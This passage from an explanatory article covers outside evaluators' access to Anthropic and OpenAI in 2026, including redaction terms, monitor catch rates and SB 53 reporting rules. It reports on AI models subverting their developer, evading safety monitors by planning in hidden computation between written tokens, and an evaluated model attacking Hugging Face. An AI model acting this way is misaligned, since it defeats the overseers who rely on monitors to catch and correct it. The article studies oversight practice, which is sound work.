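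The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that their decisions were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident.

METR thinks that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. In July it proposed that investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR would also like experiments that retrain the model without parts of its training data, to see whether those parts caused the behaviour. These experiments would take far more computing power, and probably much more of the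 developer's time, than answering seven questions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks testing internal monitoring systems at Anthropic. They also spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee, and they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies for longer periods, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

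- In the first tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator there.

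METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a large change from March, when Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing anything.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The company compares the arrangement to regulators permanently placing inspectors in large banks. An important difference is that a bank's inspectors come from a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't choose someone else.

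It is unclear how much METR can learn about the architecture of Anthropic's models. Reuters reports that it remains off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged material. A shorter version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes certain architectural details as grounds for redaction, which would mean METR might see them but couldn't publish them.

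Architecture affects how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model didn't do an unusually large amount of computation between the tokens it wrote. A model that did could plan more without leaving text for a monitor to read. If METR can't study the architecture, it has to accept Anthropic's answer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

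On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said that, depending on the task, assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo's assessment is the closest to a control evaluation. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will receive training checkpoints, records of flagged behaviour and access to the monitoring systems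 for the first stage. It will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

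If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had read the monitor's alerts for three weeks, Apollo could publish this only if the system's logs showed it or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish facts that the logs may not record.

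METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including cases that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and read training transcripts and monitoring records, which would let it compare the monitor's alerts with what the model did. If METR found 40 clear cases of misbehaviour in a random sample of transcripts and the monitor had flagged 34 of them, the catch rate would be 85 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

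If only one transcript in 1,000 contained misbehaviour, METR would need about 40,000 transcripts to find 40 cases. Other models would have to do most of the reading, and if they missed the same cases as the monitor, the measured catch rate would be too high. Even an accurate catch rate would describe behaviour that arose during training, when the model may not have been trying to evade the monitor. A red team's attacks would better test whether the monitor catches deliberate evasion. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

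Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

The table sets these arrangements beside the earlier ones. A dash marks a term that press coverage of the agreement doesn't give.

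| Engagement | Scope | Duration | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's March 2026 review | Anthropic's written case on Opus 4.6 | About four weeks | Anthropic could veto it | Sensitive information; METR could disclose that it had removed something |
| Four-company pilot | Internal agents and how companies monitor them | One-month assessment window | No approval needed, but companies could leave silently | Any non-public information about the company |
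| Hugging Face investigation | Seven agreed questions | Six days | Researchers edited the report after OpenAI's comments | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | – | No veto | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion and its detection | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
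| OpenAI and METR | One large training run; monitors still under discussion | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models | – |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | – | Findings as the work progresses | – |

The restriction on what Transluce can publish is a particular problem for control because the most worrying deployments are often internal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a public model but badly on an internal one, it could tell OpenAI about the internal result but couldn't publish it.

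### Trade secrets and security

Developers worry that evaluators who work inside a company could take its methods to a rival or reveal them in a report. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

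Employees may speak less freely when an observer is present, and METR has asked for private interviews. If an evaluator's staff can work at only one company at a time, they may be less able to notice that a company lacks a precaution others take. The evaluator would also need more people, and probably few are qualified.

Reuters has also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

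Letting evaluators in can expose trade secrets. METR agreed that the details Anthropic removed from its 2025 report could plausibly have helped competitors. Thieves may also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Company laptops, such as those Anthropic has given METR's six employees, probably reduce this risk because evaluators have less reason to copy files to their own systems.

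A secret is harder to protect when it also affects the risk. METR thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to be strong evidence about the newer one. The size of those changes is commercially sensitive, so readers get METR's judgement without the figures behind it. Letting METR state publicly that a redaction matters is a sensible compromise, because the company then can't hide the disagreement, even though METR can't prove its point.

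### Independence and scope

Critics object first that the companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to accept a borderline redaction. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR's account of its four-company pilot suggests that she is right, although METR deserves credit for publishing it.

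Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a September public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They want independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. In an October proposal, METR also called for timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR appears to meet the demand for control over findings, apart from the redactions, while OpenAI's agreements meet it only in part.

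The other main complaint is that OpenAI's agreements are too narrow. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points out that in many cases the company can approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed.

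Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes her as saying that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Such help is particularly useful for evaluating a monitoring system. Its records may show that someone closed every alert within an hour, while staff messages show that they closed them unread.

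Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue that its structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

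thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That leaves a large gap for control, since a monitor helps only if the company keeps it running and acts on its alerts.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the main safety claims. The company told NPR there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

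That reply is partly convincing. A six-person team with four months and a defined question may learn more about a monitor than a team with full access and no clear plan. But a narrow scope is more reasonable when the evaluator chooses it. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but it needs a new agreement to examine another run, even if the evidence points there.

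### What laws and standards require

Companies offered these arrangements under public and political pressure, but the main rules on AI safety leave the terms largely to them. The one-page White House Accord that leading AI executives signed in September lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but, as Reuters notes, doesn't specify how the evaluations should work.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code includes loss of control among the risks that signatories assess, and calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, so they proposed the levels AL1 to AL3. A control evaluation could provide good evidence about loss of control, but a company and an evaluator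 could reasonably disagree about whether appropriate access includes the company's monitors and alert records.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. It covers the terms evaluators work under rather than the tests they run, so it doesn't require a developer to commission a control evaluation.

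California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. A developer could describe a control evaluation to meet this requirement, but it can choose a different method. The law doesn't give outsiders the right to repeat the evaluation or inspect the monitor. New York City requires independent audits of some automated hiring tools, but those audits test for discrimination.

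SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is narrow, covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation and didn't trigger mandatory reporting.

According to ITPro, California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and describes the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court could order OpenAI to hand over logs and internal messages that its assessors can't read. Those records would show how OpenAI's safeguards performed in past incidents, but testing the safeguards against new attacks would still require the company's cooperation.
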